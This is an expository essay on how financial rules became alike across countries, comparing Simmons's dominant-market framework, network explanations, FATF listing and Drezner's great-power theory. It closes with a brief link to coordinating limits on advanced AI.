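# Large-market incentives and the international harmonization of rules, from finance to advanced AI

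## How financial rules became alike across countries, and why the cause is disputed

Harmonization is the process by which countries' rules on the same matter become alike. In finance, it dates mostly from the 1970s. Before then, banks did most of their business at home, and their supervisors had little reason to study foreign law. By the early 2000s, many countries held their banks to the same minimum level of capital, securities regulators shared evidence under standard agreements, and the European Union had decided to adopt a common set of international accounting rules. Scholars broadly agree that this convergence took place but disagree about what caused it.

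The monetary system that governments negotiated at Bretton Woods in 1944 fixed exchange rates and encouraged states to restrict flows of capital across borders. Its designers expected little private international finance, so they created no institution to regulate it. In *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, the legal scholar Verdier (2013) traces today's informal arrangements to that omission. By 1973 the major industrial countries had abandoned fixed rates, and more capital began to cross borders. Fewer than ten US banks had foreign branches in 1960, with assets below $4 billion; in 1977 more than a hundred did, with $230 billion. Cross-border trade in bonds and shares among the G7 countries, excluding the United Kingdom, rose from under 10 percent of their output in 1980 to over 140 percent in 1995, according to the political scientist Simmons (2001) in *The International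 Politics of Harmonization*.

### Why a regulator cares about another country's rules

One reason is contagion, since a bank that cannot pay its debts can leave its foreign lenders unable to pay theirs. In 1974, the collapse of Bankhaus Herstatt in Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States disrupted lending between banks well beyond the two countries. Banks are exposed to this risk because they lend heavily to one another. According to Simmons, claims on other banks averaged about 58 percent of total assets between 1983 and 1997 in the countries that report to the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

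Economists call harm of this kind, which one country's lax rule causes in another, a negative externality. Contagion is one example, and money laundering is another. An offshore financial centre that ignores laundering earns fees from drug cartels, while the neighbouring country suffers from their crime.

Cost is another reason for a regulator who wants a strict rule at home to want the same rule abroad. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors do. Requiring more capital makes banks safer and usually less profitable. If one country does this alone, its banks compete at a disadvantage, and some business may move to places with looser rules.

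Securities fraud can be hard to investigate when the witnesses and documents are in another country. For years, no regulator effectively supervised the whole of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a global bank that collapsed in 1991. Differences between sound rules also cost companies money. For decades, a foreign company that wanted to list its shares in New York had to restate its accounts under US accounting principles. This was a condition of market access, meaning permission for foreign firms or products to operate in a market.

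Verdier argues that states still try first to apply their own laws to foreign activity that affects them, and cooperate only where that fails. Cooperation takes time and compromise, and it usually requires at least one country to change its rules. The adjustment cost is what a country and its firms lose by replacing their existing rule with another. It can include new software and retraining for accountants, but also political losses, as when a reform would end a ruling group's power to steer bank loans to its friends.

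### Four standard-setters without legal power

Most of the common rules in this history come from four bodies.

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum for bank supervisors, after the bank failures of 1974. Its best-known product is the 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), founded in 1984, is the equivalent for the agencies that police stock and bond markets, and has a much wider membership. Its main achievements are agreements among those agencies to help with one another's investigations, and a standard form for what companies disclose when they sell securities abroad.

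The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its membership is limited, so the large powers can control it more easily than a body with broad membership. It has backed its standards with public blacklists and the threat of sanctions.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is a private organization that writes the International Financial Reporting Standards, the accounting rules that the European Union chose in 2002. Its budget in 2009 was only about $30 million, most of it raised from large companies and accounting firms.

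All four produce soft law, written international standards that are not legally binding. A standard takes effect when a national legislature or agency puts it into domestic rules. The Basel Committee and IOSCO are also transgovernmental networks, in which national regulators cooperate regularly and directly, without a treaty or foreign ministries in charge. Verdier's earlier article, *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), presents such networks as what regulators built in the absence of treaties and global authorities. Their first aims were modest. George Blunden of the Bank of England, the Basel Committee's first chairman, said that its purpose was not "to make far-fetched attempts to harmonise" the members' systems but to learn from one another.

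Many scholars defend soft law as the efficient choice for finance because experts can agree on it quickly and revise it when markets change. Verdier is sceptical, arguing that the informal system survives largely because it benefits regulators, big financial firms and powerful governments. He also finds it much better at removing barriers to business than at holding countries to costly rules.

It is also unclear how alike the rules became. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, governments in the region adopted many international standards under pressure from lenders. The political scientist Andrew Walter, whose research Verdier relies on here, found that several governments then let well-connected banks and companies ignore the new rules, a pattern he called "mock compliance". Counting the countries that have adopted a standard may therefore overstate how much changed.

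### Matching and defecting

Whether a common rule survives without enforcement depends on what each country gains by keeping it. Two simple games from economics cover the main possibilities. The numbers below are illustrative.

The first example is accounting, where countries A and B have different rules. Sharing one rule would be worth 3 to each, since investors could compare companies and firms could stop preparing their accounts twice. Switching to the other country's rule has an adjustment cost of 1. Each cell lists A's result first.

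| | B keeps its own rule | B adopts A's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its own rule | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A adopts B's rule | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

This is a coordination game, in which each side gains by matching the other. If B expects A to stay put, B gets 2 by switching and nothing by refusing. (If both switch, each adopts the rule the other has just dropped, so their rules still differ, which is why the last cell is negative.) Once the two share a rule, neither gains by leaving it, so nobody has to enforce it. They can still disagree over who should bear the burden of switching, and a country that can clearly manage without switching will tend to win that dispute.

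For bank capital, suppose that each country that imposes a strict rule makes the international banking system safer, which is worth 2 to each of the two countries, but loses 3 in profits and business for its own banks.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A is lax | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both are strict, each gains 2 from its own rule and 2 from the other's, and loses 3 by being strict, which leaves 1. But A does better by being lax whatever B does. Against a strict B it gets 2 instead of 1, and against a lax B it gets 0 instead of −1. The same is true for B, so both choose to be lax and get 0, although each would get 1 if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. To defect here means to refuse or break a common rule because it is advantageous to do so while others keep to it.

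A signed agreement does not change those payoffs, but a penalty for being lax does. If the penalty lowered a country's payoff by more than 1, for example because its banks lost access to a valuable foreign market, the strict rule would become the better choice in both columns. This requires somebody who can detect the lax country and is willing to punish it.

The payoffs from a real rule are hard to establish, and scholars disagree about them in the case of bank capital. Verdier treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. Simmons places it much nearer the coordination game, because banks cannot see one another's books clearly. On this view, a bank from a country with a respected rule looks like a safer partner, so other countries gain by copying the rule. Verdier answers that creditors who expect a government rescue have little reason to care about thin capital, and that if markets did enforce the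 right level, no rule would be needed. His argument is hard to fault on whether countries gain by actually complying with the rule. It is less convincing against the idea that they gain by announcing it, and Walter's evidence from Asia suggests that countries can announce a rule without complying with it.

### Pressure, markets or persuasion

Suppose that twenty countries adopt the same rule within a decade. Powerful states may have threatened them. Their firms may have been losing business under the old rule, which made copying the new one profitable. Or their regulators may have heard foreign colleagues' arguments and decided that the rule was sound. The resulting laws would look the same in each case. Simmons compares this to finding that firms charge similar prices and asking whether they colluded or competed.

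Scholars have grouped these causes into two rival explanations. In the dominant-market explanation, other countries adopt the rules that a dominant market's regulator wants because they gain by following or lose by refusing. A market is dominant if foreign firms need to enter it and it is so large that its regulator can set a rule without fear of losing business. This explanation includes both pressure and market incentives. Its best-known version is Simmons's framework, in which a leading regulator moves and others respond.

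The network explanation holds instead that rules converge because regulators who meet regularly inform, persuade and train one another. The international lawyer Slaughter (2004) argues in *Accountability in Global Governance Through Transnational Networks* that this happens even in networks with no mandate to harmonize rules. A body that surveys practice in many countries and turns it into a careful code gains authority, because regulators elsewhere want to know what works. She also cites the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who thinks that such convergence can make formal agreements easier to reach later.

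The same episode often fits both explanations. IOSCO's 1998 disclosure form closely followed one that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already used. The similarity could reflect the attraction of the American market or respect for the SEC as the most experienced agency involved.

The dispute matters because some of these causes would apply to other fields better than others. Market incentives need no enforcer, but they work only where countries benefit from copying the rules, and they may reward a country that refuses. Pressure can reach unwilling countries if the leading country cares enough to sustain it and can see what happens after the law passes. Persuasion could apply most widely because it does not require a dominant market, but regulators must have the authority to act on what they learn, and their governments and the firms they regulate must tolerate the result.

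### Whether common rules are better

Convergence is not always an improvement. The economist White (1996), in *International Regulation of Securities Markets*, argues that competition between national rules should be the default and that anyone proposing a common rule should have to justify it. Regulators have imperfect information and industries lobby them, so a national rule may protect established firms and do little for customers. Customers can escape a bad rule if they are able to take their business abroad. Harmonization would remove that option and spread the bad rule to other countries. As a warning, White cites the airlines' international association, which in his view used coordination to restrict competition. Even a sensible common rule may not suit every country's conditions.

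White accepts a common rule where a market failure crosses borders and national efforts cannot deal with it, or where harmonization removes protectionist rules or cuts the cost of doing business in several countries. He sees some value in shared bank capital standards because governments tend to rescue their large banks. Letting those banks hold little capital therefore subsidizes risk-taking, and countries that compete for banking business are tempted to increase the subsidy. A common minimum limits that temptation. He was less worried about chains of bank failures, which he thought well-designed national rules could contain. The national rules in place during the 2007–08 financial crisis fell far short of what he had in mind, and the crisis spread. His argument may still hold in principle, but it looks optimistic about what regulators will do.

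People who study advanced AI are interested in this dispute because they must choose between similar explanations. An AI limit is a rule that restricts how advanced AI is trained, tested, secured or released, and a limit in one country may do little good if developers elsewhere ignore it. Several governments have set up public institutes to test advanced AI systems, and some of these institutes already meet in an international network. If networks of regulators persuaded states to change their financial rules, AI institutes might do the same for AI limits, even where governments initially disagree strongly. If large markets caused those changes instead, the meetings matter much less, and the outcome depends on the interests of the leading AI powers, the states whose developers build the most capable systems, which are currently the United States and China.

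## A leading regulator acts first and others respond

Simmons set out her framework in 2001 partly because two popular theories could not account for what had happened in finance. The first was that money moves to the countries with the weakest rules, so governments keep loosening their own to attract it. Yet bank capital rules had become stricter. The second was that governments build international institutions to reduce uncertainty and make agreements easier to reach. If so, they should have built strong ones for finance, because its markets are so large and volatile. Instead, they created the World Trade Organization for trade and left finance to small groups of officials who wrote non-binding texts.

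In her alternative, a regulator in a dominant market changes a rule first. Other jurisdictions, called followers, then decide whether to copy it, and they may well decide not to. Finally, the first regulator decides whether their choices matter enough for it to respond.

### The leader moves and does not go back

In this framework, the leading regulator adopts a rule for domestic reasons, such as protecting investors at home or making its own banks safer. It does not wait for foreign agreement, and it keeps the rule even if nobody else adopts it. Simmons justifies this assumption by the size of the American market, which makes it worse for the United States to give up a rule it prefers than to try to change everyone else's.

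The figures she gives for the late 1990s make this plausible. The US stock market accounted for nearly half the value of the world's stock markets, and about 85 percent of foreign exchange transactions involved the dollar. About 400 foreign companies had listed their shares on the New York Stock Exchange, four times as many as in 1992. She counts the United Kingdom as a second dominant centre because London hosted more than 550 international banks. She mostly treats the two countries as allies with similar preferences. A foreign bank that disliked their rules had no other market of comparable size to move to.

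If the leading regulator will not loosen its rules, there is a limit to how far regulation can weaken, though small financial centres may still undercut one another.

How other regulators respond depends partly on their incentive to emulate, meaning what they gain from copying the leader's rule rather than keeping or adopting a different one. Followers can have a commercial reason to copy when the new rule makes countries without it look like risky places to do business, as in Simmons's reading of bank capital, or when the leader makes market access conditional on the rule.

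Other rules give countries an incentive to refuse them. For example, when most countries impose economic sanctions and stop lending to a government, the few that continue can charge it more. Simmons also imagines a medicine that US authorities have not approved but Mexican authorities consider safe. Mexico has a strong reason to allow its sale, especially because Americans cannot buy it at home.

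The leader's response depends on the size of the negative externality that a follower's refusal causes. The leader can ignore the refusal if the harm is small but has reason to apply pressure if it is large. Combining the two conditions gives four predictions.

| | Refusal harms the dominant market | Refusal does it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Followers gain by copying | Market incentives spread the rule. An international body helps with information and training. (Bank capital) | Market incentives spread the rule country by country. An international body, if there is one, mainly makes the leader's rule look multilateral. (Accounting) |
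| Followers gain by refusing | The rule spreads only under political pressure. An international body monitors countries and punishes refusal. (Money laundering) | Little harmonization, and no body with real power. Any harmonization comes from politics. (Sharing evidence about securities fraud) |

Simmons expects the leader to support a strong international body only when the leader needs help dealing with harm from abroad. This view is unusual, since many scholars of the time explained such bodies by the gains that all members share. A follower may adopt the new rule and still wish that the leader had never introduced it, because the follower can no longer return to the old situation.

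### A worked example

Suppose a small country's banks earn $100 million a year before the leader changes its rule, and complying with any new rule would cost them $10 million a year. The table compares two possible rules, in millions of dollars a year. All the numbers are invented.

| | Rule on bank safety | Rule against bank secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' earnings if the country copies the rule | 90 | 90 |
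| Banks' earnings if it keeps its old rule | 80 | 130 |
| Incentive to emulate | +10 | −40 |
| Harm to the dominant market if it keeps its old rule | 60 | 60 |

With the safety rule, refusing costs the country's banks 20, because foreign banks become wary of lending to them, while copying costs 10. The country therefore copies without pressure, and the leader only has to explain the rule and perhaps train a few supervisors.

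The secrecy rule, by contrast, gives the small country a reason not to copy the leader. Depositors with something to hide leave the leader's banks, and the small country gains 30 in new business by keeping its existing rules. Its banks would be 40 worse off if it copied the leader. The crime that these deposits support costs the leader 60.

The leader would rationally spend at most 60 on pressure, because beyond that, putting up with the harm is cheaper. To succeed, it must raise the follower's payoff from copying, relative to refusing, by more than 40. It could pay the follower 45 a year, which would leave the follower 5 better off and the leader 15 better off. A threat may be cheaper. If the leader can cut the follower's banks off from dollar payments, at a cost of 50 to them and 5 to its own banks, refusing would yield the follower 80 and copying would yield 90. But if the harm were only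 4, carrying out the threat would cost the leader more than it saved, and a follower who knew this could ignore it.

The calculation changes again if the business can move. Imagine four such countries, each with 30 in secret business, that together cause the leader 240 in harm. The leader persuades three of them to reform, and all of their secret business moves to the fourth. That country's banks now earn 220, so its incentive to emulate falls from −40 to −130. The leader still suffers the full 240 in harm, so it has gained nothing from the three reforms. Simmons therefore expects a leader to work through a broad international body when the source of the harm keeps shifting, and to make separate deals when it does not.

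### Money laundering and the failure of a direct threat

In 1986, the United States was the only country where money laundering was a crime. American officials soon saw that launderers could use banks abroad and that American banks would bear costs their foreign competitors did not, according to a talk by the political scientist Julia Morse on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

Many countries had good commercial reasons not to follow. Swiss government policy openly linked bank secrecy to "substantial economic interests of the state". Bankers in Liechtenstein complained that even a mild duty to report suspicious activity threatened their competitiveness. For some small, poor territories, secrecy looked like a development policy because they could attract foreign money by making companies easy to set up and by not asking banks to record large cash transactions.

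Congress first tried a direct threat. The Kerry Amendment, a provision of the 1988 drug law, instructed the US Treasury to negotiate with foreign governments so that foreign banks would record all cash deposits above $10,000 and give American authorities information in drug investigations. If a bank refused, the president could shut it out of the American clearing system, which banks use to settle dollar payments.

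The threat produced few results. Treasury officials opposed it, and there were fears that foreigners would build alternatives to American clearing or retaliate against US banks. Launderers were also active in so many countries that punishing a few banks would not have stopped them. In the worked example's terms, the penalty would have hurt its targets badly, but the leader doubted that the benefits of imposing it would outweigh the harm to itself.

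The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its Forty Recommendations of 1990 called on governments to criminalize the laundering of drug money, allow the seizure of criminal assets and ban anonymous accounts. Members reviewed one another, with a team examining each country's laws and the full membership then judging them. Penalties ranged from a critical letter to expulsion. Turkey, which for several years was the only member that had not criminalized laundering, changed its laws after FATF sanctioned it.

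FATF put pressure on non-members too. In 1996 it publicly attacked a Seychelles law that promised anonymity and immunity from prosecution to anyone who invested more than $10 million in approved schemes. FATF's president called the law "an incitement to criminals throughout the world". By 2000, FATF was publishing a list of jurisdictions with seriously inadequate rules and urging financial institutions to avoid them. The list included Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama and Russia.

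This history is close to what Simmons predicts when followers want to refuse a rule and their refusal harms the leader. Anti-laundering rules spread slowly and incompletely. By the time she wrote, almost all industrialized countries agreed that money laundering should be a crime, but it was still legal in much of Asia. Most countries had not accepted the American practice of reporting every cash transaction above $10,000, because their banks had lobbied hard against it.

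### What listing changed

FATF's largest recorded effect on national laws came later and concerned terrorist financing. In 2001, fewer than ten countries treated it as a crime. The September 11 attacks created strong political will to criminalize it, but many of the laws that followed had large gaps. Only about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, but more than 100 had them by about 2015.

Morse attributes the change to a new public list that FATF introduced in February 2010. A country with enough failing grades in its review becomes eligible for listing. It gets time to improve, and FATF names it publicly if it does too little. Most listed countries appear under a mild heading about improving compliance, often called the grey list. Only Iran and North Korea have faced a call for countermeasures, which amounts to a true blacklist.

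FATF cannot fine a country or freeze its money, and it has just 65 people, according to a review of Morse's book in Lawfare. Most of the punishment comes from private banks, through what Morse calls "unofficial market enforcement". National regulators require banks to check their customers and look harder at risky ones, and they impose large fines for failures, including $1.1 billion on Standard Chartered for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks need a simple way to identify risk, so they use FATF's list. They may delay payments to and from a listed country, charge more for them or stop doing business there. Local banks then ask their own government for stricter laws so that FATF will remove the country from the list.

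In her data, almost all listed countries had adopted a strong law on terrorist financing within 60 months of listing, compared with about 25 percent of countries that FATF had not listed. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law, while about 20 percent of those it never listed did. Germany and Brazil, which stayed off the list, acted more slowly than some countries on it. The countries that depended most on cross-border banking complied fastest.

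These comparisons are not experiments, because FATF listed countries for their weak laws. It also told them what to fix and removed them from the list once they had done so. Listed countries therefore had more to change and received more instruction and diplomatic attention. Even so, it is hard to explain why they started behind and finished ahead if listing had no effect. It is less certain that fear of financial loss was the main reason, although countries that relied on foreign banks responded faster, which suggests it was.

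Researchers disagree about whether listing costs a country money. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) used machine learning to choose among a large set of economic controls, and estimated that grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. A separate test found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decision. Removal from the list reversed only 40 to 70 percent of the loss. The effect appeared mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade.

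The older studies that Lagarda and Verastegui review often found smaller effects. Kudrle followed 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found that listing had little systematic effect on their share of global financial activity. Collin and colleagues used monthly payment messages and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer. Estimates also depend on which countries a study includes and how it defines listing. The 2026 results come from better-timed data and a more careful design, but one working paper should not settle the dispute.

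A country can change its law even if the financial damage is small, because its decision depends on the loss it expects, which may be larger than the real one. A finance minister who expects foreign banks to leave has a reason to act before finding out whether they would. The threat would weaken, however, if several countries ignored the list and suffered no visible harm.

Changing a law is also easier than changing what banks do. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's directive to criminalize laundering. Yet leaked data from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and field experiments have found that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, with wealthy countries among the worst. The list looks effective at spreading laws, but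 much less is known about whether it reduces the crime that led the United States to seek them. Morse notes that there is no good data on how much money is laundered. FATF's current round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts more emphasis on whether laws work in practice.

Anti-money-laundering controls have also hurt countries that posed little danger. Morse describes Caribbean states where four or five international banks once operated and only one regional bank remains, partly because of the cost of these controls. For a time, no foreign bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. This supports Simmons's claim that harmonization can leave followers worse off than before the leader acted.

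But the listing system also complicates her distinction between political pressure and market incentives. A political decision by FATF's members made private banks wary of listed countries, which gave those countries a commercial reason to reform. In the worked example, a follower that kept its secrecy would earn less than 90 once listed, instead of 130. A researcher who began studying the case after that change would see a follower copying for profit and might miss the pressure that had made copying profitable.

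### Accounting before 2001

Accounting required no comparable campaign. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz restated its accounts for a New York listing, its 1993 profit of DM615 million under German rules became a loss of DM1.8 billion under US rules.

The two accounting systems had grown out of different ways of financing companies. American and British companies had long raised money from shareholders, who wanted to know how profitable a company was. In much of continental Europe, companies based their reports on their tax accounts, which could obscure profits. These differences might confuse investors, but they did not threaten American banks or bring crime to American cities. The SEC, the US securities regulator, could therefore insist on its own rules and wait for others to respond.

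Many foreign companies thought access to American investors was worth the cost of adjusting. In April 1996 the German conglomerate Veba adopted US accounting principles, and its chief executive explained that "we all have to play by the same rules". Swiss, French and Belgian companies were moving to American or international standards. Even Easdaq, a new European stock market that the European Commission had encouraged, chose American standards.

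Simmons finds the international body almost incidental in this case. The International Accounting Standards Committee, the predecessor of today's accounting standard-setter, received little American support and knew that its standards would have little credibility unless the SEC accepted them. The standards that the SEC did accept were close to American practice. European governments worked through the committee anyway because openly adopting American rules was politically harder. In her view, the committee gave mostly American standards a multilateral appearance.

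Her evidence that the American market attracted companies is good, but it is weaker evidence that national rules became alike. When Veba adopted US accounting principles, German accounting law did not change for the thousands of companies that were not seeking American investors. A company that pays for a second set of accounts shows how much it values those investors, but its government may still prefer the old law. The European Union's decision in 2002 to adopt international standards is also hard to reconcile with a theory that has one leading rule.

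### The agreements that should not have spread

An adviser in one country may propose a trade to a fund manager in another, who then buys shares in a third. A fraud investigator may therefore need records that only a foreign agency can obtain.

Foreign agencies had reasons to refuse. Their own firms did not want them to reveal confidential trading positions, and the agencies disliked helping the United States prosecute their citizens for acts committed at home. Simmons thought the harm to the United States was also limited, since a fraud whose records are held abroad does not threaten the banking system the way a large bank failure does. Followers gained little by cooperating and the leader had little reason to force them, so her framework predicted little harmonization.

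Yet the agreements spread widely. The SEC pioneered them in 1986 as bilateral memoranda of understanding, which set out when one regulator will pass information to another but are not legally binding. By the end of 1997, US regulators had more than 90 memoranda and similar agreements, British regulators 45 and French regulators 28. Regulators from 49 countries had signed at least one, and 21 of these countries had signed their first with the United States.

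Simmons calls this the most uncomfortable fit for her framework. She concludes that she probably underestimated the harm to the United States from failed fraud cases. The solution also took little effort. The SEC could make deals with the few countries that mattered most, and each side had a reason to keep its promise because it would need help later. As Simmons predicted, the international body, IOSCO, circulated model agreements and gave advice but did not enforce anything.

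After the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995, regulators wanted more from their information-sharing agreements. Barings had built up dangerous positions on exchanges in Singapore and Osaka, and no single regulator could see the total. In March 1996, 49 exchanges and clearinghouses and 14 regulators signed wider agreements to share such information. Simmons sees this as support for her framework, because regulators moved from bilateral to multilateral agreements once they feared a larger harm.

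That is reasonable for the agreements after Barings, but her explanation of the earlier ones is less satisfying. She raised her estimate of the harm after seeing that regulators had cooperated, and this approach could explain almost any outcome. She may also have misjudged the regulators' incentives and so put the case in the wrong cell of her table. A regulator that signs a memorandum gets help with its own investigations, so it may have had a real incentive to join even though its firms did not.

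### What the framework leaves open

Part of the difficulty with the memoranda is measurement. Simmons admits that it is hard to say in advance how much harm a negative externality will do, and asks how anyone could rigorously calculate the harm to the United States if other countries ignored bank capital standards. The harm from money laundering is no easier to calculate. She cites estimates that launderers moved up to $100 billion in drug profits through the US financial system each year, but this is the amount moved, not the damage done. Without an independent estimate of the harm, inferring that it was large because the United States applied so much pressure makes the argument circular.

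She also takes the leader's wishes as given, which is a sensible simplification for explaining how a rule spreads but a problem if the leader chooses the rule with foreigners in mind. In her own account of bank capital, worries about banks from countries with looser rules helped bring American and British regulators to a common standard. A regulator that waits for an ally before acting does not fit well with her model of a leader who would act regardless.

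Simmons also does not try to explain what the rules contain, and this gap matters in her money-laundering case. The United States pressed other countries to criminalize money laundering and to require reports of large cash transactions. Both demands addressed the same harm, but most industrialized countries accepted the first and rejected the second. Differences in cost to the banks probably explain much of this split. Predicting it would require calculating the incentive to emulate for each provision separately, which Simmons does not do.

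Market size may also be too simple a measure of power. In *Even Giants*, first presented in 2004, Bach and Newman compare securities rules with rules on personal data and argue that regulatory capacity matters too. A government with a large market has little influence if it has no agency able to write and enforce rules for that market. Simmons recognizes that expertise is part of American and British dominance, but the same countries had both the large markets and the experienced agencies, so her cases cannot show how much each contributed.

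Several findings would count against her framework. The clearest would be a dominant regulator withdrawing a rule because followers had refused to copy it. Another would be a group of countries adopting and enforcing a costly rule without facing pressure or gaining business from it. It would also count against the framework if the leader spent heavily to spread a rule when other countries' failure to adopt it did the leader no harm, or if countries adopted rules soon after their regulators had met foreign colleagues, regardless of how much they depended on the leader's market. Morse's finding that countries reliant on cross-border banking complied fastest supports the framework on this last point.

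To make such tests fair, researchers would have to estimate the follower's gain and the leader's harm before knowing the outcome. They would also need more cases. Simmons chose one case for each combination to illustrate her argument, and the same two countries dominated the market in all four. Her cases can show that followers' incentives varied from rule to rule, but not what would have happened if no country had been dominant or if two dominant countries had wanted different rules.

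## When two or more large markets must agree

By the early 2000s, the European Union was writing financial rules for a market that foreign firms could not easily avoid. Simmons's framework has one leading regulator, with Britain mostly on its side, so it offers little help when two dominant markets want different rules. The political scientist Drezner built a theory for this situation in *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* (2005) and developed it in a book, *All Politics Is Global* (2007).

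Drezner calls a government a great power if it regulates a large internal market. In 2007 he counted two, the United States and the European Union. Each had a market of more than $10 trillion, and together they took 41 percent of world imports. He argues that agreement between them is "a necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance". In his account, a rule they agree on will spread even to countries that dislike it, but without their agreement no effective worldwide rule will appear, whatever smaller countries, campaigners or international bodies do.

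Whether large markets agree on a rule depends mostly on adjustment costs at home. Globalization increases what governments gain from sharing a rule, but Drezner thinks it does little to reduce the cost of changing an old one. In an essay for Cato Unbound, an online debate forum, he borrows an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman: people who can leave a business threatened by a new rule may do so, while those who cannot will put their effort into politics. Farmers, for example, cannot move their fields abroad the way a bank can move a trading desk. Drezner therefore expects agreement to be hardest over land, labour and consumer products.

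### Two large markets and a small one

Suppose two large markets, A and B, each gain *b* if their rules match, and a market that switches to the other's rule pays an adjustment cost of *a*. Each cell lists A's result first.

| | B keeps its own rule | B adopts A's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its own rule | 0, 0 | *b*, *b* − *a* |
| A adopts B's rule | *b* − *a*, *b* | −*a*, −*a* |

In the earlier accounting game, *b* was 3 and *a* was 1. Both markets want their rules to match, but each would rather keep its own rule and get 3 than switch and get 2. Whenever *b* is greater than *a*, the two markets have this kind of coordination problem and disagree about whose rule to adopt.

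The quarrel can hurt both sides. If neither can tell what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each switches to the other's rules with a probability of one in three. Their rules then match only four times in nine, and each side gains 1 on average, less than the 2 it would get by giving way in an orderly agreement. A government can avoid this outcome by passing its law first and making it hard to undo, because the other side then gets 2 if it switches and nothing if it doesn't.

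With the adjustment cost *a* raised to 5 and *b* still at 3, A keeps its rule whatever B does. If B stays put, A gets 0 by staying and −2 by switching. If B switches, A gets 3 by staying and −5 by switching. The same is true for B, so the two markets end up with rival standards. More meetings would not help, because neither side has misunderstood the other, but a payment might. If B switched, A would gain 3 and B would lose 2, so A could pay B 2.5 and leave each of them 0.5 better off. Once *a* is more than twice *b*, no payment can leave both better off, because the adjustment cost exceeds their combined gain.

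A small market, C, is in a different position. Suppose matching A's rule is worth 6 to C, matching B's is worth 4, and switching to either costs 2. C nets 4 by copying A, 2 by copying B and nothing by keeping its own rule, so it copies A. It can't persuade A to switch instead, because A might gain only 0.1 from matching such a small market.

If A and B share a rule, copying it is worth 10 to C, so C would accept any adjustment cost below 10. If the cost were 12, C would lose 2 by copying and would refuse. But if A and B threatened to withdraw market access worth 5 to C, C would do better to copy the rule and lose 2 than to refuse and lose 5.

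### Four kinds of standards

Drezner classifies outcomes by whether the great powers agree and how other countries align. The table follows a summary by the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller in Cato Unbound's *Best of the Blogs* (2007) and uses Drezner's cases as examples.

| Great powers | Other countries | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Mostly content | Harmonized standards | Technical management of the internet |
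| Agree | Many object | Club standards | Financial codes after the 1990s |
| Disagree | Divide into two camps | Rival standards | Genetically modified crops |
| Disagree | Have widely scattered interests | Sham standards | Internet content |

Club standards come from a small body that excludes the objectors and then persuades or coerces them. Sham standards are principles that governments sign but nobody enforces. Mueller agreed, with some regret, that Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on free expression, is one.

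In this theory, international bodies matter less than their members' interests, because the great powers can choose which body to use. When the International Telecommunication Union looked like an awkward place to manage the internet's technical side, the United States and the EU turned to a new private body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers.

The club case comes from the financial crises of the 1990s. Afterwards, American and European governments wanted stricter rules and expected to benefit from a more stable system. Financial firms in developing countries faced high adjustment costs. The great powers had weighted votes in the international financial institutions, but these bodies preferred to decide by consensus, which made them hard to influence. The United States and the EU therefore set standards through smaller groups such as the Financial Stability Forum, created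 in 1999. Financial firms in rich countries were not keen on the new codes either, so their governments were not simply acting on the industry's wishes.

This is good evidence that two great powers can issue a code over objections, but weaker evidence that other countries will obey it, since Walter's cases of mock compliance in Asia date from the same period. Drezner's claim is much easier to defend if "effective" means that countries adopt a rule rather than comply with it. The two-market game also leaves out the temptation to defect, which matters for rules such as bank capital requirements.

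Genetically modified crops are Drezner's main example of rival standards. The United States dominated their production, while the EU kept tightening its rules on them. Farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups had few ways to escape a rule they disliked, so changing the rules would have been costly on both sides. Each side promoted its own rules in friendly international bodies. Neither persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split between the two sets of rules.

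Drezner's 2005 article explains why a split between great powers over rules can last. A rule becomes more valuable as more countries use it, so each great power competes for allies. Rules become more alike within each camp but continue to differ between camps.

Four cases cannot establish that a condition is necessary and sufficient. Jonathan Bach, who reviewed Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* for an ethics journal, points out that the world the book describes had existed for only twenty or thirty years and that all of its cases were still changing.

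### Florini's objection

Ann Florini, a scholar of global governance, replied in Cato Unbound that Drezner "badly overstates his case". She objects partly that his analysis starts too late, after governments have decided what they want. A handful of large American companies persuaded US trade negotiators to put patents and other intellectual property on the agenda of the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s. They then encouraged European companies to lobby their own governments for the same thing. On her account, this cross-border campaign partly shaped the great powers' interests.

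She also thinks Drezner pays too much attention to formal rules. When drug companies tried to use their new patent rights during the AIDS epidemic, activists organized a worldwide campaign against them. The companies dropped a legal case against South Africa. Glaxo gave a South African manufacturer the rights to its AIDS medicines, and Merck offered deep discounts in many developing countries.

Drezner's essay had already discussed this campaign as a possible exception to his theory. In 2001, WTO members issued the Doha Declaration, which allowed flexibility on patents to protect public health. The United States and the EU then worked to narrow that flexibility, and the United States signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms. Drezner concluded that activists win publicity and occasional moral victories but have little long-term effect. He granted that smaller states can block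 decisions in bodies with universal membership, but said that the great powers then take the issue to other forums.

This is a reasonable answer about the content of treaties, but it leaves out what the companies did. If a rule is meant to change how firms behave, activists achieved some of that without an agreement between the great powers.

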